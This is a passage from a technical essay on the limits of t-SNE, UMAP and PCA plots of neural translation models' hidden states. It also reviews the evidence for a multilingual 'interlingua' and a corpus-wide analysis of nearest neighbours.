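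Neighbour lists have the same weakness. Adding a constant doesn't change the order of the neighbours, so a lookup by Euclidean distance would return the same cells in the same order for the impostor. Only the distances would show that the first neighbour was hardly closer than the thousandth. Seq2Seq-Vis wouldn't show this, because its designers removed the chart of neighbour distances.

### Unstable plots and missing outliers

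Very similar datasets can also produce very different plots. Bergam and colleagues prove that any two plots t-SNE can produce from the same number of points can come from datasets whose squared distances differ by arbitrarily small amounts. They started with 200 points that were all the same distance apart and changed the squared distances by at most about 1 per cent. Depending on the changes, t-SNE drew strikingly different patterns. When all points are almost equally far apart, tiny differences decide which ones count as neighbours.

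A single extra point can have a similar effect. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE displayed both clusters. When they added one point at the overall average, it became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the clusters disappeared from the plot. UMAP preserved the clusters better with one such point, but not with several.

Real text vectors were more robust. In a t-SNE plot of 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics, halving the silhouette score took 220 carefully placed points. Nobody would deliberately place such points in a datastore, although some hidden states are neighbours of an unusual number of others.

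Outliers are a more practical concern for error analysis, since an engineer would want to notice a hidden state unlike anything in the training data. t-SNE tends to hide such states. Each point's affinities add up to 1, so even an isolated point has neighbours that t-SNE pulls towards it. Bergam and colleagues prove that, for any large dataset, the gap t-SNE leaves between one dot and the rest is at most about 3.3 times the width of the rest. In their experiments the gap was seldom more than 0.2 times that width. In a sample of 5,050 points of financial data, 50 of them fraudulent, PCA kept most of the frauds apart from the other points, while t-SNE mixed them in.

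### Why most neighbour graphs need more dimensions

t-SNE was designed to preserve neighbours rather than distances, but a two-dimensional plot can't always preserve neighbours either. Suppose two points are neighbours if they lie within a fixed distance of each other. In a plane, a point can have at most five neighbours if no two of them are neighbours of each other. If a hidden state has six such neighbours, every two-dimensional plot must get at least one of these relationships wrong.

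Snoeck, Bergam and Verma (2025), in *Compressibility Barriers to Neighborhood-Preserving Data Visualization*, turn this observation into a general result. They represent a dataset as a graph in which a link joins each pair of neighbours. A layout preserves the graph if there is some radius *r* such that linked points are closer than *r* and unlinked points are at least α × *r* apart. With α = 1, a reader could recover every link from the layout, while a smaller α tolerates some overlap. For more than 82 points, all but a vanishing fraction of graphs need at least

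(log₂ n − 2) ÷ (2 log₂(8/α))

dimensions, even in spaces much more flexible than an ordinary plot. This number grows slowly. With α = 1 it reaches 3 only at about a million points, so the theorem is more important for ruling out any fixed number of dimensions than for its verdict on a particular plot. In ordinary Euclidean space the requirement is much harsher. Recovering every link then takes a number of dimensions that grows in proportion to *n* for most graphs.

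A result about "most graphs" may not apply to hidden states, because a graph picked at random from all possible graphs links about half of all pairs, whereas a datastore might link each state to only twenty neighbours. Snoeck and colleagues address this by showing that sparse graphs, in which every point has the same small number of links, typically also need more dimensions as the data grow, at a rate of log *n* / log log *n*. Most graphs with built-in clusters also need more dimensions as the data grow.

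But even a random sparse graph has no geometry behind it, whereas the neighbours in a datastore come from positions in space. If the states lay on a flat sheet, a plot could show them without loss. Paths, cycles and groups in which every point is a neighbour of every other are also easy to draw. The theorem makes faithful plots of large datasets unlikely by default, but whether a particular dataset can be plotted faithfully depends on its shape.

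### How closely hidden states resemble the worst cases

t-SNE does display clusters that are round and far enough apart in the original space, according to proofs that Bergam and colleagues credit to Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) and Arora and colleagues (2018). So a well-made plot is fairly good at revealing strong clusters, but weak clusters may also look strong. Yang and colleagues (2021), however, found real datasets that had clear clusters but did not meet the conditions of the proof, and t-SNE drew them badly.

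The impostor is weaker evidence against t-SNE than it first appears, because it keeps the order of all the distances. A researcher who only wanted to know which cells were most alike would get the same answer as from the real data. t-SNE did not invent the clusters in that case, but it exaggerated them, so a researcher who asked how different two groups were would get a wrong answer.

The impostor can also need nearly as many dimensions as it has points, which for the cells would be close to 2,637 instead of 50. Researchers study whether hidden states spread out like this by estimating their intrinsic dimension, the number of independent features needed to describe the data locally. It can be far smaller than the length of the vectors. For example, a sheet of paper has an intrinsic dimension of two even when it is rolled up.

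One family of intrinsic-dimension estimators uses how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. In *d* dimensions, the number of points within a radius grows with the *d*-th power of the radius, so to double the number of neighbours, the radius must be multiplied by 2 to the power 1/*d*. In a plane the radius grows by 41 per cent, but in twenty dimensions it grows by only 3.5 per cent. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, applied an estimator of this type to five language models with hidden states of 4,096 numbers. They found intrinsic dimensions in the tens at most layers, with a peak in the middle of the network. A plot of a middle layer may therefore lose more than a plot of an early one.

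*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the estimated dimension peaks at about 19 to 22 in six other models, or 1 to 3 per cent of the available dimensions. *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime* (2024) finds that this kind of estimate stays flat as models get wider, but the number of straight directions that PCA needs to capture 99 per cent of the variance rises in step with the width. The states seem to lie on a surface with few dimensions that curves through many, so a plot of only two straight directions would probably represent them poorly.

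The closest measurements for translation models come from *Exploring Geometric Representational Disparities Between Multilingual and Bilingual Translation Models* (Verma, Murray and Duh, 2023), which averaged the final hidden states of each sentence and counted the directions with more than 5 per cent of the strongest direction's variance. In models trained on tens of millions of sentence pairs, the encoder used about 10 to 41 of its 512 dimensions for a given language pair, and the decoder used about 47 to 122. Averaging removes differences between the words of a sentence, so single-word states may well need more dimensions.

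These figures put hidden states between the easy cases and the worst ones. Their dozens of dimensions won't fit into two, but are far fewer than the thousands that a perfect impostor can require. In a round cloud of points, distances typically vary by about 16 per cent around their average in 20 dimensions, but by only 1.6 per cent in 2,000.

However, de Bodt and colleagues found that the distances between their Wikipedia paragraphs were nearly all similar, so text vectors may have the same problem. Plots of hidden states probably exaggerate clusters to some degree, but few are likely to be as misleading as the impostor. An analyst can get a first idea of the risk for a particular model by drawing a histogram of the distances between its states.

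### How researchers use the plots

Even an accurate plot is a poor way to answer some questions. Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, reviewed 136 papers that present tools or methods for visual data analysis. Drawing on earlier benchmarks and user studies, they rated t-SNE and UMAP as suitable for finding neighbours, clusters and outliers. They rated PCA and multidimensional scaling as better for judging distances between points or clusters, cluster density, and how well separated labelled groups are.

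t-SNE appeared in 75 of the papers and UMAP in 31, and researchers used both for all seven tasks. About 44 per cent of the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. Others defended t-SNE or UMAP as faithful to the data while using it for a task that it handles badly. PCA and multidimensional scaling were no guarantee of good practice, since roughly half of their uses also failed to match the task.

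The ratings are coarse, as Jeon and colleagues admit, because they don't account for a method's settings, which the papers almost never reported. The rating for outliers also conflicts with the results of Bergam and colleagues. The rating rests mainly on a user study in which people picked out outliers better with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA. Both findings can be true, because a dot slightly outside a cluster may be easy to spot even when the plot doesn't show how extreme it is. But the fraud example shows that t-SNE can lose the outliers, so their absence from a t-SNE plot is not good evidence that a dataset has none.

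Jeon and colleagues also interviewed 12 people who use projections in their work. Eight had adjusted t-SNE or UMAP settings by hand to get an attractive or easily interpreted plot with well-separated groups, and four did so without understanding what the settings did. Three had chosen UMAP because they thought reviewers might object to anything else. One recalled, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification." Adjusting settings this way is a serious problem for anyone who treats published clusters as evidence, because the author may have searched for the settings that produced them.

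Eight specialists in projection methods, interviewed separately, agreed that misuse persists despite many published warnings. Five of them partly blamed the software, because t-SNE and UMAP have polished libraries and most alternatives do not.

The sample covers only one research community, but Cashman, Keller and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in biology, chemistry, physics and business. For *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains*, they read 71 papers closely and found that misinterpretation was common. Authors often used a plot to confirm that known groups appeared, then used the same plot to generate new hypotheses. The confirmation makes the plot look trustworthy, but it is little evidence for patterns that nobody has checked. The same applies to plots of translation models, such as Google's well-known pictures of sentences in several languages,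 where readers are tempted to interpret the distance between groups.

### Checks for a projection plot

The most direct check is neighbour recall, which measures how many of the original neighbours are still neighbours in the plot. Let Nᵢ be the *k* nearest neighbours of point *i* in the original space and Mᵢ its *k* nearest dots in the plot. De Bodt and colleagues define

Q(k) = (1/n) × Σᵢ |Nᵢ ∩ Mᵢ| ÷ k

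where the vertical bars count the points that are in both sets. A random layout would score *k*/(*n* − 1) on average, and a rescaled version takes this into account:

R(k) = ((n − 1) × Q(k) − k) ÷ (n − 1 − k)

R is 0 when a plot keeps as many neighbours as a random layout would on average, and 1 when it keeps them all. If a plot of 1,001 hidden states keeps 30 per cent of each state's twenty nearest neighbours, and a random layout would keep 2 per cent, R is (300 − 20)/980, or about 0.29.

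De Bodt and colleagues calculated the recall of the ten nearest neighbours for several datasets, along with the correlation between distances in the original space and in the plot:

| Data | Measure | PCA | t-SNE | UMAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia paragraphs | Neighbour recall | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| | Distance correlation | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Mouse brain cells | Neighbour recall | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
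| | Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Human genomes | Neighbour recall | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| | Distance correlation | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

A recall of 0.26 for the Wikipedia paragraphs is far above the chance level of about 0.00002, but it also means that about three quarters of a paragraph's closest dots are not among its ten true neighbours. PCA preserved the overall arrangement of the brain cells very well but was almost useless for identifying their neighbours. An analyst who cares about one state, such as the one for *dunkel*, can calculate the overlap for that state alone or look up its neighbours in the original space.

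Neighbour recall can't detect exaggerated clusters, because adding a constant to the squared distances leaves both sets of neighbours unchanged. The analyst needs a score that uses the original distances, such as the silhouette score. The groups should come from outside the plot, such as the language or part of speech of each word. If the analyst circles clusters in a plot and then scores them on the same data, the score will be too high. A low score doesn't prove that the groups are meaningless. In the shifted example with *dunkel* and *Reisen*, the score was only 0.04, yet each state's nearest neighbour was still the other use of the same word. Comparing the score with those for randomly shuffled labels would help distinguish weak groups from none.

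Sometimes an expected cluster is missing from the plot instead. Van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich (2025), in *Why Can't I See My Clusters?*, suggest examining the affinities or neighbour graph that the software computes before it draws the plot. They define precision as the share of a point's link weight that goes to points with the same label, while recall reflects how many of the points with that label it is linked to. If both are high and the plot still shows no cluster, the problem is in the layout step. If they are low, no layout based on those links could be expected to show one. This check helps diagnose missing clusters but does not guard against exaggerated ones. Both versions of the *dunkel* example have a precision of 0.79 because their affinities are identical.

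Repeating the projection from different starting positions shows which features depend on chance. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets and found that stability varied widely. In one case, the number of apparent clusters changed from run to run. Aligning the plots and taking the median position of each point gave a more dependable picture with little change in the usual quality scores.

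Agreement between runs can be misleading, though. The researchers also projected a featureless three-dimensional cloud of random points, and the plots were almost identical every time, with the same meaningless dense and sparse patches, because UMAP consistently fitted the noise in that sample. Adding around 1 to 5 per cent random noise to the data before each run reduced this effect and left the quality scores largely intact. Another option is to leave out a random part of the data each time. For hidden states, this also tests whether a cluster depends on which sentences happened to be in the datastore.

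## Projection plots in translation research and the claim of a shared interlingua

Researchers drew ambitious conclusions from the best-known plots of translation models, which came with few of these checks. They took the first plots as evidence that a network trained to translate arranges phrases by meaning. They took later ones as evidence that a network trained on several languages develops an interlingua, a representation of meaning that the languages share. If networks did develop one, an engineer could look up the neighbours of a Portuguese sentence among English ones, and any sentence outside the shared region would be an obvious candidate for a translation error.

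The weak version of the interlingua claim is that a sentence's representation is closer to those of its translations than to those of unrelated sentences. The strong version is that the network represents a sentence the same way whatever its language. A plot in which translations are grouped together is consistent with both versions.

### Phrase maps from 2014

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, described an early English-to-French system without attention. Its encoder compressed each sentence into 8,000 numbers, which were the decoder's only information about the source sentence. They argued that because a translation is a kind of paraphrase, training should give sentences with similar meanings similar representations. They plotted the hidden states of a few phrases with PCA and concluded that the states were sensitive to word order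 but fairly insensitive to the difference between active and passive sentences.

The plot supports the first half of this conclusion better than the second. Points that are far apart in a PCA plot are also far apart in the original space, so the separation by word order is real, but points that look close may differ along the directions PCA discarded. That risk is smaller than usual here because there were so few phrases (six points, for instance, can differ in at most five independent directions). Still, a few chosen phrases can only show that the network sometimes behaves this way.

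In *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, from the same year, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) used a fast version of t-SNE to map 5,000 randomly selected phrases, each represented by 1,000 numbers. Close-ups of three areas of the map showed phrases about lengths of time, names of countries and regions, and phrases with similar syntax. They wrote that the network clearly captures both semantic and syntactic structure.

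Random selection was an improvement, and t-SNE is best at preserving small local groups. But the researchers chose which three regions to enlarge, and phrases about time often share words such as *days* or *years*. A map based on simple word counts might contain the same group, so it is hard to say how much the network contributed without that comparison.

### Google's 74 sentence triples

*Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System* (Johnson, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) did much to make the interlingua claim well known. The system used a single encoder and decoder for all its languages, and a special token at the start of the source sentence specified the target language. It could also translate between two languages that were never paired in its training data, which is known as zero-shot translation. A model trained to translate between English and Portuguese and between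 English and Spanish scored 24.75 BLEU from Portuguese to Spanish, compared with 30.91 for separate systems translating via English.

To find out how this worked, Johnson and colleagues examined a model trained to translate between English and Japanese and between English and Korean. They collected 74 triples of sentences with the same meaning in the three languages and used the model to translate each sentence into the other two languages. This gave six translations per triple, or 444 in total, a third of them in the zero-shot directions between Japanese and Korean. The decoder computes one context vector per step, for a total of 9,978 vectors across all the translations. They projected these vectors into three dimensions with t-SNE and joined the steps of each translation with a line.

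Colouring the points by triple revealed well-defined clusters, each of a single colour. One cluster, shown in close-up, contained translations from all three source languages. The plot justifies the claim in the paper's abstract that such analyses hint at an interlingua, but not the stronger claim in its conclusion that the models learn a form of one.

Some of the closeness comes from the design. In the earlier example with encoder states (2, 0) and (0, 4), another target language might reverse the weights and move the context vector from (1.5, 1) to (0.5, 3). But with any such weights, the context vector lies on the line between the two states.

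When the system translates the same English sentence into Japanese and into Korean, the two inputs differ only in the language token. If the encoder states stay nearly the same, both sets of context vectors must come from nearly the same region, whether or not the model has an interlingua. The six translations of a triple form 15 pairs, and three of those pairs share a source sentence. Only the other 12, which compare different source languages, test the claim of a shared interlingua.

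The enlarged cluster passes this test, but its sentence is "The stratosphere extends from about 10km to about 50km in altitude." Johnson and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that Korean and Japanese text shares many word pieces, including numbers and names. *10km* and *50km* can look identical in all three languages, so the cluster may partly reflect shared tokens. Adding sentences with the same figures but different meanings would have helped separate the effect of shared meaning from that of shared tokens. Because t-SNE can exaggerate clusters, the plot also doesn't show how much closer the translations were to each other than to unrelated sentences.

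### The Portuguese–Spanish model

Johnson and colleagues got a less tidy plot from a second model, which they trained only from Portuguese to English and from English to Spanish. They plotted 459 translations of 153 triples, including zero-shot translations from Portuguese to Spanish. Many of the zero-shot translations formed a large separate region, while others lay among the translations from the trained directions. Those in the separate region tended to have lower BLEU scores.

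To measure this without relying on the plot, the researchers treated each translation as a path through the original 1,024-dimensional space. If a sentence has *n* word pieces with vectors y₀ to yₙ₋₁, the path γ passes through them at evenly spaced moments between 0 and 1:

γ(i / (n − 1)) = yᵢ

Between these moments, the path moves in a straight line. The dissimilarity of two paths is their average distance at *m* matching moments, where *m* is the number of word pieces in the longer sentence:

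D(γ₁, γ₂) = (1/m) × Σᵢ d(γ₁(i / (m − 1)), γ₂(i / (m − 1)))

Here *i* runs from 0 to m − 1, and *d* is the distance between two points. Suppose one path goes from (0, 0) to (2, 0) and another goes through (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 3). The longer path has three points, so the comparison uses the start, middle and end of each path. The first path's midpoint is (1, 0). The straight-line distances are 1, 1 and 3, and the dissimilarity is 5/3, or about 1.67.

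Johnson and colleagues computed the dissimilarity between each zero-shot translation and a translation of the same sentence in a trained direction. This dissimilarity had a correlation of −0.42 with the BLEU score of the zero-shot translation, so greater dissimilarity tended to go with worse translations. A linear relationship with dissimilarity accounts for about 18 per cent of the variance in BLEU (0.42² ≈ 0.18).

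This correlation is better evidence than the plot because it was calculated without t-SNE. The true relationship might be stronger, since BLEU is a noisy measure of single sentences. But unusual sentences could have both odd vectors and bad translations. The formula also compares words by their relative position, so a difference in word order increases the distance even if the meaning is the same. The researchers called the correlation moderate and said a definitive answer would require further investigation.

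The separate region also raises doubt about how stable the encoder states are. The translations from Portuguese into English and into Spanish started from the same sentences, yet many appear in different parts of the plot. Attention may have weighted the source words differently, or the language token may have changed the encoder states considerably.

### Plots that separate by language

In *(Self-Attentive) Autoencoder-based Universal Language Representation for Machine Translation*, Escolano, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2018) deliberately tried to build an interlingua. They gave Turkish and English separate encoders and decoders and trained the encoders to produce correlated sentence vectors. The two languages still formed separate clusters in a UMAP plot, which suggested that they did not share an interlingua.

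A follow-up paper, *From bilingual to multilingual Neural-based Machine Translation by Incremental Training* (Escolano, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa, 2019), added Kazakh and plotted 381 sentences available in all three languages. The languages separated again in the plot. Yet the English decoder could use the Turkish encoder's output, scoring 14.82 BLEU, compared with 14.31 for an ordinary system.

The training reward helps to explain this. Correlation does not depend on the average or scale of the values. If three sentences have the values 1, 2 and 3 in one language and 101, 102 and 103 in the other, the correlation is a perfect 1, although the two groups are far apart. The encoders could therefore earn a high reward without placing both languages in the same region.

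Rewarding small distances instead caused a worse problem: all sentences collapsed into one small region, and the decoder ignored the source. In a plot coloured by language, this could look like a perfect interlingua. Closeness between translations is therefore informative only when unrelated sentences are further apart.

Escolano and colleagues also used a test that needs no plot. They encoded the same sentence in English and in Turkish, then decoded both versions into English. The decoder reproduced the English input with a BLEU score of 90.50, but the two English outputs scored only 14.91 against each other. The vectors were usable but far from interchangeable. The gap somewhat overstates the difference, because a good translation, unlike a copy, can use different words.

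*From Bilingual to Multilingual Neural Machine Translation by Incremental Training* (Escolano, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa, 2019) plotted 130 sentences in Spanish, English, French and German. The encoder outputs clustered by language. Inside the English decoder, however, the English, French and most of the German sentences lay together, while the Spanish ones stayed apart. The French and German encoders were trained directly with that decoder, which may explain the difference.

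In the Spanish decoder, some sentences had nearly the same position for all four source languages. One was the short text *Caja Libre!*, whose translations included the non-words *librecorrespondinte* and *cisiguinente*. The positions of another sentence, about applying a definition in daily life and on social networks, were far apart, yet Escolano and colleagues judged that its meaning had survived. That judgment was generous, because the version from English left out the social networks and the version from German contained the non-word *dadadato*, although the version from French was understandable.

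They concluded that closeness in the plot was not associated with better translations. But they based this on individual examples and gave no correlation, and the positions came from UMAP. Their conclusion does not contradict the correlation of −0.42 that Johnson and colleagues found in the original space, since a correlation of that size allows many exceptions.

*Multilingual, Multi-scale and Multi-layer Visualization of Intermediate Representations* (Escolano, Costa-jussà and colleagues, 2019) presents a later tool that adds some of the original distances to the plot. Lines join the most dissimilar translations, and the user can read off their cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity). The plots suggested that translations move closer together in the higher layers of the decoder.

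In *A neural interlingua for multilingual machine translation*, Lu, Keung and colleagues (2018) obtained the kind of plot that Escolano and colleagues had hoped for. Their model had a separate encoder and decoder for each language, with a shared layer in between that turned every sentence into 50 vectors of 512 numbers. They averaged each sentence's 50 vectors and projected the averages with PCA. English, French and Russian versions of the same sentence appeared close together and clearly apart from other sentences.

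However, the plot contains only four groups of sentences, or twelve points. The sentences are about government bonds, forests, training activities and nuclear weapons, so a representation that captured only the topic could also separate them.

The same paper also reports a classification test, which is weaker evidence than its accuracy suggests. Lu and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise positive reviews from the vectors of English reviews alone, then applied it to other languages. It was right for 89.2 per cent of German reviews and 91.1 per cent of French ones, but 86.7 and 88.5 per cent of those reviews were positive, so always answering "positive" would have done nearly as well.

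The most informative result from Lu and colleagues is that a shared layer produced a usable shared representation only when the training tasks required one. When they trained the model only to translate into and out of English, zero-shot translation between French and Russian scored below 1 BLEU. No decoder had to handle both English and non-English source sentences, so training did not require the encoders to represent them alike. After they also trained the model to reproduce sentences in their own language, zero-shot translation from French to Russian reached 18.24 BLEU.

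### Comparing languages without a plot

*SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced singular vector canonical correlation analysis, a way to compare two sets of vectors directly. To apply it to translation, researchers first average the hidden states of each sentence. They then build a table for each language, with one row per sentence, so that corresponding rows have the same meaning.

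The calculation has two steps. The first, which is closely related to PCA, keeps the directions that account for most of the variance in each table, often 99 per cent. The second finds a weighted sum of the columns in one table and a weighted sum in the other that correlate as strongly as possible across the sentences. It then looks for further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The SVCCA score is the average of these correlations:

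ρ̄ = (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + … + ρₖ) / k

SVCCA measures whether two languages arrange their sentences in a similar way. Shifting, rotating or stretching all the vectors of one language doesn't change the score, so values of 1, 2 and 3 in one language and 101, 102 and 103 in the other would count as perfectly similar. A high score is therefore compatible with the separate clusters that Escolano and colleagues saw, and it doesn't guarantee that a sentence's translation will be among its nearest neighbours.

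*Investigating Multilingual NMT Representations at Scale* (Kudugunta, Bapna and colleagues, 2019) used SVCCA on a transformer trained on 103 languages. It compared the languages on almost 3,000 test sentences available in all of them, so differences in content could not explain differences between languages.

Related languages had similar representations. Serbian and Croatian were each other's nearest neighbours even in their starting vectors, although the Serbian text was in Cyrillic and the Croatian in Roman letters, with no word pieces in common. Higher in the encoder, similarity depended more on language family and less on script. When the model translated into English, the source languages' representations also became more similar from layer to layer, but at the top they were still "far from perfectly aligned". *The Reality of Multi-Lingual Machine Translation* (2022) puts the similarity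 scores in that comparison at around 0.5 to 0.6.

Such a score is hard to interpret alone, because the method always finds some correlation by chance. For 3,000 sentences with unrelated random vectors, the expected score would be about 0.27 if the first step kept 300 directions per language, and about 0.51 if it kept 1,000. Comparing scores between languages or layers is safer than relying on absolute values, as long as the number of directions is similar. Shuffling the sentences of one language and repeating the calculation would give a baseline for chance.

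Kudugunta and colleagues also found that representations of the same English source sentence diverged as they moved up the encoder, depending on the target language. This weakens one objection to Google's clusters, because translations of the same source sentence would not automatically be close together if the language token changed the encoder states as much in that earlier model.

When the researchers compared individual tokens instead of sentence averages, however, the divergence disappeared at the top layer. They suspected an artefact because tokens in different languages don't line up. But the source sentences here were the same English sentences, so a token-by-token comparison seems reasonable.

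### How the target language shapes the encoder

By 2024, researchers disagreed about what the encoder does. Some had used t-SNE plots to argue that it produces a language-neutral representation of meaning, while others had used SVCCA to argue that it prepares the sentence for the target language. Qu, Ding and Watanabe (2024) set out to explain this disagreement in *Languages Transferred Within the Encoder*.

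They argued that the earlier comparisons lacked a reference point, and proposed to get one by having the model "translate" a sentence into the language it was already in. Their models had never been trained to do this but did it fairly well. On one dataset, English to English scored 73.49 BLEU, compared with 44.04 for German to English. They used the encoder states from this task as a proxy for how the model ideally represents a language. The proxy is less convincing for Turkish, which scored only 36.58.

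Suppose an English sentence has a token that requests English output. Qu and colleagues compared its encoder states with those of two alternatives:

| Comparison | Source language | Requested language |
|---|---|---|
| The German version of the sentence, also bound for English | Different | Same |
| The same English sentence, bound for German | Same | Different |

In the last two of the six encoder layers, sentences with the same target language were the more similar, even though their source languages differed. Models with eight and ten layers showed the same pattern. Qu and colleagues concluded that the encoder moves a sentence into a region for the target language, and that sentences with the same meaning line up inside that region.

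Both views can therefore be correct for the same model. A plot of sentences that are all being translated into English can show clusters by meaning, and a comparison across target languages can show separation by language.

Qu and colleagues' explanation of zero-shot errors is less secure. In their t-SNE plots, the states for zero-shot translations were mixed up with those for translations into English, and they inferred that the encoder had failed to move the zero-shot states to the right region. In Google's Portuguese–Spanish plot, by contrast, many zero-shot translations were in a region of their own. Both studies link poor translations to unusual positions, but they differ in which positions count as unusual. Neither plot refutes the other, because the models and the types of vector also differed.

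The finding may also depend on where the system puts the target-language token. Qu and colleagues studied models that put it in the source sentence. Several widely used open models, including M2M and mBART50, give it to the decoder instead, so their encoders compute the same states for a source sentence whatever the target language.

### Newer measurements and the claims that hold up

In his 2025 thesis, *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, David Stap directly measures the cross-lingual similarity of context vectors, the type of vector that Johnson and colleagues plotted. He finds that greater similarity correlates strongly with larger gains from multilingual training. This correlation is at the level of languages, so it doesn't show whether a particular sentence with distant vectors is badly translated.

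The thesis also examines which features of the languages and training data predict the similarity. The most important was the number of training sentences available in several languages at once, ahead of features such as how closely the languages are related. This fits the experience of Lu and colleagues. Models seem to develop shared representations to the extent that their data and tasks encourage them, so an interlingua found in one model may be absent from another.

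The thesis reports experiments with large language models on 132 translation directions. Models fine-tuned on the most varied set of languages translated best, even for language pairs that a more specialised model had been trained on. A shared representation could explain this, but so could more varied training, and better translations alone don't show how the hidden states are arranged.

These measurements contradict the strong version of the interlingua claim. Similarity between source languages is incomplete even at the top of the encoder, and the target language can affect the states more than the source language does. The measurements do support a more limited claim that multilingual models represent related languages in similar ways, and that representations of source languages become more similar through the encoder when the languages share a target. In one model, zero-shot translations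 with more distant context vectors tended to be worse.

The weak version remains plausible, but the evidence for it is less direct than it appears from the plots. SVCCA cannot establish that a sentence is closer to its translation than to unrelated sentences, because it ignores shifts between languages. Establishing this requires comparing distances or neighbours for many sentences in the original space. Even if two states are close, they might not work equally well in the decoder, which researchers can test by replacing one with the other.

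## Counting nearest neighbours over a whole corpus

Ghader and Monz (2019), in *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, compared neighbours in the original space for a very large number of words, although within one language rather than across translations. They examined how a word's hidden state differs from its starting vector, and whether that difference varies between recurrent and transformer encoders. Their counts cover far more of a model than the few lists in a case study, but counting more lists won't correct any distortion that affects neighbour lists in general.

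### The models and the measures

Ghader and Monz trained a recurrent model and a transformer for each translation direction between English and German. They kept 100,000 random sentence pairs out of the training data, then ran the source sentences through the models and saved the encoder states. The recurrent encoder processed each sentence forwards and backwards, and each of its states joined 512 numbers from the forward pass to 512 from the backward pass. Each transformer state came from the top of six layers and had 512 numbers. The transformer translated somewhat better, with 27.36 BLEU against the recurrent model's 25.51 on the 2017 English-to-German test.

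For words that occurred between 10 and 2,000 times, they found the ten nearest neighbours of every hidden state by cosine similarity. They also found the ten nearest neighbours of each word's starting vector, which researchers usually call its word embedding. A word has one list of embedding neighbours but a separate list of hidden-state neighbours for each occurrence. Coverage is the share of hidden-state neighbours that are also embedding neighbours:

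coverage = |H ∩ E| ÷ |H|

H is the set of hidden-state neighbours and E is the set of embedding neighbours. Suppose the four words nearest to the hidden state of *light* in *a light in the window* are *lamp*, *glow*, *candle* and *curtain*, and the four nearest to its embedding are *lamp*, *glow*, *heavy* and *bright*. Two of the four words in H are also in E, so coverage is 50 per cent.

Ghader and Monz then replaced E with the words that WordNet, a hand-built database of English word meanings, links directly to the query word. These are its synonyms, antonyms, and broader and narrower terms. For German they used GermaNet, a similar database.

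They also compared the syntax around a word with the syntax around each of its neighbours. From an automatic parse of each sentence, they took the smallest phrase around the word or neighbour, ignored the words themselves, and counted the matching parts of the two structures. If the word's phrase has four parts, the neighbour's has five, and two parts match, precision is 2/5 and recall is 2/4.

| Measure | English source: recurrent | English source: transformer | German source: recurrent | German source: transformer |
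|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage by embedding neighbours | 18% | 37% | 24% | 33% |
| Coverage by WordNet or GermaNet | 24% | 67% | 51% | 74% |
| Parse-tree precision and recall | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.11 |

The transformer's neighbours were more often related in meaning to the query word, while the recurrent model's neighbours were slightly more similar in syntax. The difference in how often neighbours were related in meaning was large for most parts of speech. For English nouns, WordNet coverage was 19 per cent in the recurrent model and 65 per cent in the transformer. For adverbs, however, embedding coverage was slightly higher in the recurrent model.

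Ghader and Monz point out that these results agree with earlier tests of the two designs. Tran and colleagues (2018) had found recurrent models better at tasks that depend on sentence structure, such as making a verb agree with its subject. Tang and colleagues (2018) had tested both subject-verb agreement and word-sense disambiguation (choosing the right meaning of an ambiguous word), and the transformer's advantage in word meaning fits their results. The match is encouraging, but with only two designs to compare, random guesses about which is better at syntax and which is better at meaning would match both earlier findings one time in four.

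### Sentence position and reading direction

In the recurrent model, both kinds of coverage rose over the first few words of a sentence and fell from about the fifth word. In the transformer they did not fall. Sentence length alone cannot explain this difference. Late positions occur only in long sentences, which may differ from short ones in other ways, but both models read the same sentences.

Ghader and Monz also analysed the two passes of the recurrent encoder separately. Embedding coverage was 12 per cent for the forward pass and 24 per cent for the backward pass, and WordNet coverage was 18 and 29 per cent respectively. Forward coverage declined towards the end of the sentence, where the forward pass has processed the most words. They concluded that the forward pass collects more context, while the backward pass retains more information about the word itself.

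Backward coverage stayed almost constant except at the very beginning of the sentence. Accumulated context alone doesn't explain this, because coverage should then decline towards the start, where the backward pass has read the most. Word order or the decoder's use of the two halves may also play a part, and the halves might have different roles in another recurrent model.

A further measure concerns how tightly the neighbours surround a state. Ghader and Monz call it a variance and define it as

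v = (1/n) × Σₖ (1 − xₖ)²

where xₖ is the cosine similarity of the *k*-th neighbour. This is the mean squared cosine distance from the query. A variance would measure how much the neighbours' distances differ from their own average. If two neighbours both have a similarity of 0.8, v is 0.04 although the variance is zero. If their similarities are 1.0 and 0.8, v drops to 0.02 although the variance rises to 0.01.

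In the recurrent model, v was lower near both ends of a sentence, so the neighbours there were closer to the query. This may be because words near a boundary have similar surroundings. The transformer did not show this pattern.

### What the percentages measure

The overlap of two neighbour lists can't measure how much of the information in the hidden states the embeddings already capture, though Ghader and Monz interpret the 18 per cent this way. Suppose a hidden state consisted of an exact copy of the word's embedding, followed by much larger numbers that described the context. The context would determine the neighbours, so coverage could be close to zero even though the hidden state kept everything in the embedding.

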